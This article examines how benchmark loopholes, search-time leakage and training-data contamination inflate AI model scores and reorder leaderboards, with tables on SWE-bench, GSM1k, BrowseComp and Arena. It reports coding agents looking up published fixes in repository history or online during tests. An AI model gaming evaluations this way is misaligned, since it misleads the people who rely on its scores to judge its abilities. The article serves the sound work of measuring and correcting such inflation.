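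Cursor made two changes together when it removed the history and restricted the internet. This gives a reasonable estimate of the inflation from both routes, but not from either one alone. Separating them takes four sets of runs. In an invented example, they might look like this:

| | Web open | Web closed |
|---|---|---|
| **History open** | 80 | 78 |
| **History closed** | 79 | 68 |

Closing the history alone lowers scores by one point and closing the web alone lowers them by two, but closing both lowers them by 12, because agents that lose one route take the other. An auditor who tested each repair separately and added the results would estimate the inflation at three points and might decide that neither repair was worth making.

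Testers also have to close the loophole equally for every entrant. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* reports an evaluation in which the testers could block history searches in some agents but not in others. Where they could not, they marked any successful run containing such a search as a failure. The unblocked agents will tend to rank too low, because they fail a task if they search the history, while a blocked agent that tries to search can still solve the task honestly.

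### Re-ranking SWE-bench Multilingual

Jain published scores with and without the restrictions for 18 entries on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software repair tasks in nine programming languages. The restricted scores show how all 18 would rank with the loophole closed. The labels in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

| Entry | Open score | Open rank | Closed score | Closed rank | Loss |
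|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 1 | 82.03 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 88.86 | 2 | 80.67 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 3 | 80.47 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.7 (xhigh) | 83.74 | 4 | 78.60 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09 | 5 | 79.26 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.8 (medium) | 81.87 | 6 | 77.84 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.7 (high) | 81.42 | 7 | 77.75 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51 | 8 | 74.36 | 14 | 5.2 |
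| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 9 | 71.60 | 18 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 10 | 75.20 | 11 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 11 | 74.40 | 13 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.7 (medium) | 77.33 | 12 | 75.72 | 9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 77.30 | 13 | 74.70 | 12 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 76.80 | 14 | 73.30 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 15 | 76.06 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (high) | 76.11 | 16 | 75.22 | 10 | 0.9 |
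| Opus 4.7 (low) | 75.89 | 17 | 72.64 | 17 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30 | 18 | 74.20 | 15 | 1.1 |

The average loss is 4.0 points. Of the 153 pairs, 30 change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.61.

Of the 30 reversals, 29 are among the lower eleven entries. In the top seven, only fourth and fifth place swap, and all seven stay ahead of the rest. Tau for the lower eleven alone is −0.05, so their order with the loophole open does not predict their order with it closed. Their scores with the loophole open lie within 4.2 points of each other, but closing it lowers those scores by between 0.3 and 7.5 points.

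Three entries account for most of the movement. Composer 2.5 falls from ninth to last, and the two Opus 4.6 entries climb from 15th to eighth and from 16th to tenth. Of the 30 reversals, 20 involve at least one of these three.

Opus 4.8 (max) ranks first in both rankings, but its lead over Opus 4.7 (max) shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.6 with the loophole closed. The smaller lead could change which model someone chooses if the older one were cheaper.

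#### How far to trust the new order

Jain's table has no error margins and no repeat of the open test, so it can't show how much of the reordering behind the tau of 0.61 is due to chance. Some of the lower entries would have changed places even with the loophole left open. In the closed ranking, eighth to 15th place lie within 1.9 points of each other, so Opus 4.6 (max), in eighth, could easily belong several places lower.

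The difference between the largest and smallest losses is more certain. Composer 2.5 lost 7.3 points more than Opus 4.6 (max). If each score came from a single run per task, and 10% of tasks switched between pass and fail when repeated, then on 300 tasks each loss would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two losses would have one of about 2.6. The 7.3-point difference is nearly three times that. More runs per task would reduce the standard errors.

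The 18 rows also aren't 18 independent entrants. They come from six models, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 supply five rows each. Versions of one model probably share habits, so counting all of them gives some models far more weight in tau than others. With only the highest setting of each model, the comparison looks like this:

| Model | Open rank | Closed rank |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 2 |
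| Composer 2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 |

Two models trade third and last place, while the other four keep their ranks. This swap changes the order of five of the 15 pairs, and tau drops to 0.33.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with the companies whose models it tested, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the results are least favorable to Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, and Jain says the company doesn't treat that model's standard SWE-Bench Pro score as reliable.

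### Do newer models gain more?

Jain concludes that exploits are far more common with newer, more sophisticated models. For the Opus models at their maximum setting, the drop in score on SWE-bench Multilingual grows from 0.3 points for version 4.6 to 4.3 for 4.7 and 9.1 for 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, it grows from under one point for Opus 4.6 to 14.1 for Opus 4.8.

A loophole can distort estimates of progress even when it doesn't change the ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scores 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with the loophole open, but only 6.0 points higher with it closed. About three-fifths of the apparent improvement therefore came from the loophole.

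The pattern has exceptions. At the highest setting in the table, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and the newer GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. The loss hardly changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at the "high" setting, though it grew at the other four.

The low starting point for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues found that the same model lost 6.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro when they removed only the future history. Jain found a loss of under one point after removing the history and restricting internet access. The prompts may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models did better when the prompt set a target such as 50 or more tool calls, which may have encouraged Opus 4.6 to look around more. Jain notes that attempts to exploit the loophole became more frequent when the prompt told a model to keep working without stopping.

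Claude Opus 5, a still newer model, seems to have looked up answers less often. When Dan and colleagues tested it on SWE-Bench Pro V2 with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, or 5.0%. Opus 4.8 had found the published fix online in 57% of Jain's runs. The tasks and harnesses differed, so this doesn't prove that Opus 5 is less inclined to copy, but an auditor can't estimate how much the loophole inflates a new model's score by extending the trend from older models.

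### Small effects in web search

Closing a loophole can also show that it hardly matters. Several examples come from agents that search the web, which may find the test question and its answer while looking for evidence. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, using three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. One of their tests was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts.

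On about 3.4% of the exam's questions, the agents retrieved copies of the exam from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on those questions dropped by about 15%. This drop lowers accuracy on the whole exam by about half a percentage point at most.

NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, describes this result as a fall of about 15% in performance but doesn't mention that the figure applies only to the affected questions. A reader could easily take it for the fall across the whole test, which would overstate the real loss about 30-fold.

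Half a point can still matter between closely ranked models, particularly when only some of them gain it. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. NIST says a loophole is unfair because it in effect penalises models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

Blocking Hugging Face also revealed an effect that an earlier comparison had missed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the agents did no better on questions with a leaked answer than on the rest, but the leaked questions may have been harder. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on those same questions fell for one of the agents, Sonar Deep Research. Comparing the same questions before and after the block removes differences in difficulty. And because Han and colleagues selected questions by what an agent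 had retrieved, not by whether it had passed, bad luck in the second run should not inflate the loss.

Their estimate covers only one website. In another condition, they limited the search to pages from before the benchmark's release, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, were lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages on other websites may also leak answers, though they may contain legitimate information too. Switching search off would prevent all such leaks but also remove an ability these agents depend on. Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it.

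#### An estimate without a re-run

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, report that leaks found during a search can inflate scores by up to 4%. They compared different groups of medical questions from six benchmarks, assuming the groups were equally difficult. On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, their main agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions where no search returned a page associated with a benchmark.

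The second figure is based on only 77 questions, and its standard error of 4.6 points is larger than the supposed inflation. The same comparison gives an implausible result on MedMCQA, where the agent could retrieve the answers to almost a quarter of the questions. It scored 87.3% overall and 90.2% on the questions whose answers it could not retrieve, which would mean that the leaks lowered its score by about three points. More likely, the agent found benchmark pages more often on questions that were hard for it. Only a re-run with those pages blocked could distinguish between the two explanations.

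#### Anthropic's BrowseComp correction

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its results on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. An improved detector had flagged 11 questions on which a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had found the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it by 0.87 points instead of 0.24.

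Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged questions in its multi-agent test, but only five answers were still correct in the re-run. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The six lost questions account for 0.47 points of that 0.55-point drop, and Anthropic doesn't explain the rest. Sonnet, the weaker model, may have depended more on the leaks, but with only 11 questions each, the difference between Opus's eight correct answers and Sonnet's five could easily be luck. Opus 4.6 scored well above Sonnet both before and after the correction.

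Anthropic re-ran only the flagged questions, which takes much less compute than repeating the whole test. This is sensible with so few flags, but it can't reveal exploits that the detector missed. It also leaves the unflagged results as they were, including any that were due to luck, while flagged passes may fail the second time by chance.

For the tests with a single agent, Anthropic marked the flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them. This affected three answers for Opus 4.6, whose score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and nine for Sonnet 4.6, whose score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. If the single agents would have passed a rerun on the same share of flagged answers as the teams did, the corrected scores are too low by about 0.2 points for Opus 4.6 and 0.3 for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic rechecked only each model's best-scoring single-agent configuration, so the other configurations' scores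 may still include passes that the new detector would flag.

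## Estimating the effect of test questions leaked into training data

The effect of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is harder to measure than the effect of a website that leaks answers during a test. An operator can block the website and run the test again, but to learn what a contaminated model would have scored without the leak, someone would have to retrain it from scratch on the same data minus the test questions. Only the developer could do that, at roughly the original cost, and only if it could find every copy and paraphrase of the questions.

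Auditors therefore need a substitute for the missing clean model, one trained without the leaked questions. They can write a new test, compare results on older and newer questions, alter the old questions, deliberately contaminate small models, or give every ranked model the same extra training.

### A fresh test of the same kind

If new questions closely match the old ones, a contaminated model should do worse on the new ones. The drop in its score has three parts:

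drop = score inflation on the old test + difference in difficulty + noise

The difference in difficulty is easy to mistake for inflation. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, when they rebuilt the ImageNet test. Researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost ten years, which could have inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period, hiring workers to check the labels, and sampling 10,000 images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test, and chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

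If tuning had caused the fall, the later models, which came from more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most. Instead they lost slightly less. A straight line through the results gives

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each extra point on the old test was worth more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

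The ranking of more than 60 models hardly changed. The original leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. The other six models in the paper's summary table moved by at most one place.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new version of the widely used school arithmetic test GSM8k. Human writers produced its 1,205 problems without help from AI. The team matched the two tests on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Fourteen people in timed sessions solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two older language models, which could not have trained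 on GSM8k, did about equally well on both tests.

The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Some Claude models did better on GSM1k, which is consistent with signs that it is slightly easier than GSM8K. If it is easier by one point, each model's drop understates the inflation of its GSM8K score by one point.

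Comparing two models' drops removes this error. If one model loses 8 points and another gains 1, the first had about 9 points more inflation, however hard the new test is. This differential inflation can reverse their order. Someone who only wants the order can rank the models by their fresh scores, because a change in difficulty that affects all models equally can't reorder them. On GSM1k, differences of up to 8 points could easily reorder models in the middle of the table, but the leaders' scores had little inflation.

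Leaked questions probably caused only part of the drop in scores. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they have trained on, but across models, the rank correlation between the probability of the GSM8k test text and the drop in score was only 0.29 (Kendall's tau). One of the models with the largest drops gave the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8k problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on the benchmark. A fresh test therefore estimates the combined inflation from all these causes.

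#### When the new test is much harder

Comparing drops works only if the change in difficulty lowers every entrant's score by about the same number of points. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) show how badly this assumption can fail. Their automated system keeps collecting new software repair tasks from GitHub, and they run every model five times in the same simple harness. They compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025.

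| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Drop | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2 | 21.9 | 13.3 | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 62% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 82% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 65% |

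The first model lost 16.4 points more than Qwen2.5-72B, but this difference doesn't measure how much more leakage inflated the first model's score, because Qwen2.5-72B had only 11.3 points to lose. The new tasks are also probably harder for all models. People vetted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, whereas Badertdinov and colleagues warn that their automated process may let through some tasks that nobody could solve from the description.

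A safer method is to compare entrants that had similar scores on the old test, or to fit a line through all entrants, as in the ImageNet study, and look for those well below it. The two DeepSeek models are the closest pair at the top. The March release led by 4.5 points on the old tasks and trailed by 0.6 on the new ones. If both had kept 62% of their scores, the March release would still have led by 2.8 points. The 3.4-point gap between that expected lead and the actual result is about twice its standard error from run-to-run variation alone, and the published percentages imply only about 105 new tasks. This is only weak evidence of extra inflation in the March release's old score.

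Two neighbouring pairs swapped places, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.81. Scores changed a lot overall, but the ranking did not clearly change, because the gap in each of those pairs was within the noise on the new tasks.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest material in its training data. Questions written after that date can't have leaked into it, so a drop between older and newer questions may reveal inflation. As with a fresh test, the newer questions may simply be harder. A method called difference-in-differences corrects for this by using a second model as a control, one too old to have trained on either set:

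estimated inflation = (model's drop) − (control's drop)

The assumption is that without leakage both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. The results in *SWE-rebench* allow a rough example, with a control that came out in December 2024:

| Model | January 2025 tasks | March–April 2025 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 26.7 | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 (control) | 19.1 | 21.9 | +2.8 |

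GPT-4.1 dropped by 4.4 points while the control gained 2.8, so the estimated inflation on the January tasks is 7.2 points. GPT-4.1 would still lead the control by 4.8 points if all of that inflation were subtracted.

The estimate is uncertain, however. Three other models from 2024 could serve as controls, and the estimate ranges from 4.9 to 7.4 points depending on which control is used. Each set has only about a hundred tasks, so the selection of tasks could also account for several points. GPT-4.1's release in April 2025 doesn't prove that its training data reached January. If the data ended earlier, neither set leaked and the true inflation is zero.

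Suitable controls are also hard to find for the best models. A control has to be older, so it is usually weaker, and the SWE-bench Verified comparison shows that a change in difficulty can lower a strong model's score by many more points than a weak one's.

Date comparisons can also miss leakage, or suggest it where there is none, because the result depends on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) made two kinds of question from the same source material. AI-generated questions showed a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the text. They also had an AI model make a simple change to the questions in benchmarks with a known drop after the cutoff, such as the programming test LiveCodeBench, and the drop disappeared for the same models. A flat line across the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a test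 is free of leakage. The study does not estimate how many points leakage added or examine whether it changed a ranking.

### Altered questions

Rewording an old test is much cheaper than writing a new one. The 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, cost more than $120,000, according to *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Rewording works only if the new version is as hard as the old one and having memorised the old one no longer helps.

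Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of altering questions. Some kept the meaning, for example by replacing words with synonyms, translating the question or adding wrong options. Others used an AI model to write new questions on the same material. The researchers took ten models that had passed three checks for contamination and trained them on the test questions of five benchmarks. They could then compare each contaminated model with its clean original, which an auditor of a public leaderboard can't do.

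They scored each method in two ways:

fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same mark before and after the change

resistance = share of altered questions on which the clean model and its contaminated copy get the same mark

An unchanged test has perfect fidelity but may have poor resistance. Replacing an arithmetic test with a history test might give high resistance, but the new test would not measure arithmetic.

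Earlier researchers often checked only whether the altered test returned a contaminated model's total score to that of the clean model. This can mislead because equal totals can come from different correct answers. For example, if a clean model gets only the first two of five questions right, and its contaminated copy gets only the last two right on the altered test, both score 40%, but their results differ on four of the five questions.

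No method resisted contamination significantly better than the unaltered test across all five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. Altering a test may therefore leave much of the inflation in place, and if scores do fall, it may be because the questions now test something else. These measures are stricter than a leaderboard needs, though, because changes on individual questions can cancel out in the total score. They also don't show whether the altered tests would rank contaminated models correctly.

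#### Disguising familiar code

Stronger alterations are possible when the test is a piece of software. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did, and reworded the bug reports. Three models attempted all 500 tasks:

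| Model | Original | Disguised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |

The last two models changed places, but the final gap of 0.6 points is too small to establish an order.

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered each model's score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, whereas rewording the bug report did not lower the two GPT models' scores at all. An auditor who had only reworded the reports might have concluded that the scores were not inflated.

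To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% on these tasks both with and without the disguise. The difference-in-differences estimate of the inflation on the older tasks is therefore 11.2 points.

This is better evidence than the loss alone, but the check is small. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its original score on the older tasks. A 24% loss on the newer ones would have been only four or five of the 19 tasks it solved, and chance could hide a loss of that size. The researchers also checked only one of the models. Even if the 11.2-point figure is right, not all of it comes from leaked answers. Many of the repositories hold popular software, and a model's familiarity with that code would also help it do real work there.

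#### Altering the model's input directly

An auditor can also keep the questions and interfere with the model's recall of them. Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, make small changes to the numbers that represent a question inside the model. They choose these changes using a second, less contaminated model, and report that the method removes much of the effect of leakage with little harm to performance on clean questions. Earlier methods of this kind often lowered clean scores noticeably, and an auditor could mistake that drop for a sign of inflation. The new method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial model. It also needs a suitable second model.

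Chai and colleagues point out that deleting the leaked questions isn't a simple solution either, because the remaining questions form a different test. Deletion also becomes unreliable when contamination is moderate or severe.

### Contaminating models on purpose

The effect of a leak is easiest to measure when researchers control the leak. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch, with different numbers of copies of the MATH test in their training data. MATH is a set of 5,000 competition problems for which a model has to write out a solution. The models had from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the test copies ranged from zero to 3,162. The team trained one model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

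| Copies of the test in the training data | Effect on the share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Close to the clean model's score |
| About 100 | A sharp jump to the maximum |

Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though those copies made up a smaller share of their training data. Each model trained on 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per parameter. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies make up about 2% of the training data for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest.

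Training for longer on fresh text diluted the effect. Clean models got better at predicting the test text, but models that had trained on enough copies of it got worse. It took about 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter models to get worse, but only one for the 93-million-parameter models.

The contaminated models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to the uncontaminated level, close to zero. Sun and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but their models were about ten to a hundred times larger than the largest one here, and their questions mostly had short answers. A capable model may still recall the answer to a reworded question, while a tiny one has to reproduce a long solution word for word.

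Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had a similar effect. At 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, to the level of a clean model. The same leak could therefore inflate scores on a leaderboard that tests at temperature 0 and barely affect scores on one that tests at temperature 1.

The experiment compares doses rather than competing products, so it doesn't measure how often leaks change real rankings, but it shows how they could. Entrants trained on ten copies or fewer would score close to their clean level, while an entrant past the jump would outrank every clean model in the experiment, because the clean models solved almost nothing.

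This method assumes that small models respond to leaks in the same way as the models on a leaderboard, which is doubtful here. A leading model can solve many of the problems itself, so a leaked solution doesn't raise its score on those. The GSM1k results fit this. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of inflation. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept the test out of that one model's data alone, and suspected instead that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it saw the old ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that the thresholds may shift with scale, and they tested only one benchmark.

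### The same training for every model

Even without leaked questions, a developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on material that resembles the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" and stress that it isn't malpractice, though it distorts comparisons. According to a summary by their institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, older and newer models follow the same relation between scale and accuracy on MMLU once scores are corrected for this practice.

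Because the practice a model has already had can't be removed, the alternative is to give the other models practice too. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, does this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers gave every model up to five passes through the same training questions, chose the best version using a separate set of questions, and then ran the test. This produced 1,464 trained models, one for each model and benchmark.

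They had no true ranking to compare with, so they measured how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed.

| Benchmarks compared | Kendall's tau, tested directly | Kendall's tau, after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (short factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It couldn't have risen that much unless many models changed rank, so this is the clearest evidence here that unequal preparation affects models' rankings as well as their scores.

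Agreement alone doesn't prove the new rankings are right, because identical training could also erase real differences between models. One further result makes that less likely. Before the extra training, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have trained on. For models without instruction training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-trained models, the average was only 0.51.

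The method relies on the extra training bringing every model to the same level of preparation. The training can equalise familiarity with a type of question, but it doesn't give the other models the leaked answers that one model has memorised. It may partly weaken that model's memory of the answers, but it isn't a reliable way to remove a leak. When Schaeffer and colleagues further trained their heavily contaminated models on the separate MATH training problems, those models became worse at predicting the test solutions.

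Unlike most leaderboards, the method ranks models by what they could do after further training, which suits a company that plans to do that training. Someone who wants to use a model as it comes may still prefer the direct ranking. The method also can't re-rank most of the leading models, because many developers of commercial models restrict further training and many newer benchmarks have no training questions.

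#### Choosing the training data

The choice of training questions can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 examples. Its score on MATH500, a 500-problem version of MATH, varied by more than 16 points, which could easily decide a ranking.

Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question to teach it the format. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer. Using a different initial question changed the score by less than one point. Because this method trains the model on the test itself, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost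 the same.

They used the method to compare a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. After equal practice, the gap almost vanished and the order changed, with the original model beating several of them. A version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept its lead.

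This version is vulnerable to leaked answers, because a model that has memorised an answer will tend to give it most often, and the training will reward that answer.

### Signs of leakage without an estimate

Much of the evidence for contamination shows that a model has seen a test, but not how much that raised its score. Before disguising the repositories, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave each model a task's identification number and a few fragments of the bug report, then gradually revealed more. Human experts checked whether the model produced details it had not been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. These shares are far larger than the 6 to 11 points that scores fell on the full benchmark when the team disguised the repositories. As with flagged runs, a model may recall details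 of a task it could have solved anyway.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage less directly. In their control condition, one copy of a model passed a question on in full to a second copy, which answered it. In the other conditions, several copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant text before passing it on. Many models answered better than in the control condition, by differing amounts, although damaging the questions should not have helped. Song and colleagues suggest that the combined fragments triggered memories of the test.

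They used only 100 questions, so each is worth a full point, and trying several numbers of copies raises the chance that one beats the control by luck. Even if their explanation is right, the gain from damaged questions doesn't measure how much the ordinary score is inflated, so it can't be subtracted from a leaderboard entry or used to tell which models would change places.

The MATH experiment shows that a leak can be detectable and still have little effect on scores. Including a single copy of the test in the training data made almost all the models better at predicting the solutions than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated any amount of training without the test would. But with up to ten copies, the models solved hardly any more problems than models trained without the test.

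## Rankings built from votes: selective entry, style and rigged votes

An entrant can gain points on a leaderboard built from votes without giving better answers, even though there is no answer key to leak. The best-known example, Chatbot Arena, opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers without naming them. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then has four choices: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

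### From votes to scores

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena then converts them to a more readable scale:

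score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, a model with a 10-point lead should win about 51% of its battles against the other model. A 50-point lead means 57%, and a 100-point lead means 64%.

The method can also compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A wins 60% of its battles with B, and B wins 60% of its battles with C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. Multiplying them gives 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This works only if each model's strength can be described by a single number. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a re-analysis of Arena's public votes, reports that the predicted odds between related versions of a model can be wrong.

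For a model with n votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√n points. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11.0 after 1,000. The real errors are somewhat larger, partly because Arena has given extra weight to rarely seen match-ups since July 2025. Models whose confidence intervals overlap can share a rank on Arena, so a few points of inflation may not change any model's rank.

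### Picking the best of several entries

A developer often produces several versions of a new model. If it enters them all anonymously and publishes only the highest score, that score will probably include some good luck.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for this practice by sampling 5,864 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4. They attributed ten to Google, one each to xAI and Reka, and none to academic labs. Some attributions may be wrong, since they rely on the models' own answers. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

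The gain from luck is easy to estimate if the variants are equally good. Each variant's score is then the same true score plus random error, and the highest of N scores will on average exceed the true score by

gain = e_N × s

where s is the standard error and e_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | e_N | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 1,000 votes each |
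|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 24.7 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from luck at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case in their appendix, using an approximation that is too high for so few variants. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about how much luck adds. Even 17.7 points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal rival only from 50% to about 52.5%.

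As with other loopholes, the order of the entrants can change only if some gain more than others. With 3,000 votes per variant, a developer that tests 27 variants has an advantage of about 13 points over one that tests a single model, but only 3 over one that tests ten.

LMArena also argues that the gain soon disappears, because the published model keeps collecting new votes. If the early votes stay in the calculation, the gain shrinks in proportion to their share of the total:

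remaining gain = original gain × early votes / (early votes + new votes)

A gain of 14.3 points from 3,000 early votes shrinks to 8.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000. It stops shrinking if Arena stops showing the model. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles over seven weeks in spring 2025.

#### Luck or a better model

The larger disagreement is about variants whose true scores differ. In the main simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, which implies that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for just ten variants, and LMArena disputed a claim of that size.

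*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena team, objects that Singh and colleagues chose this spread and that the result depends on it. The note also argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

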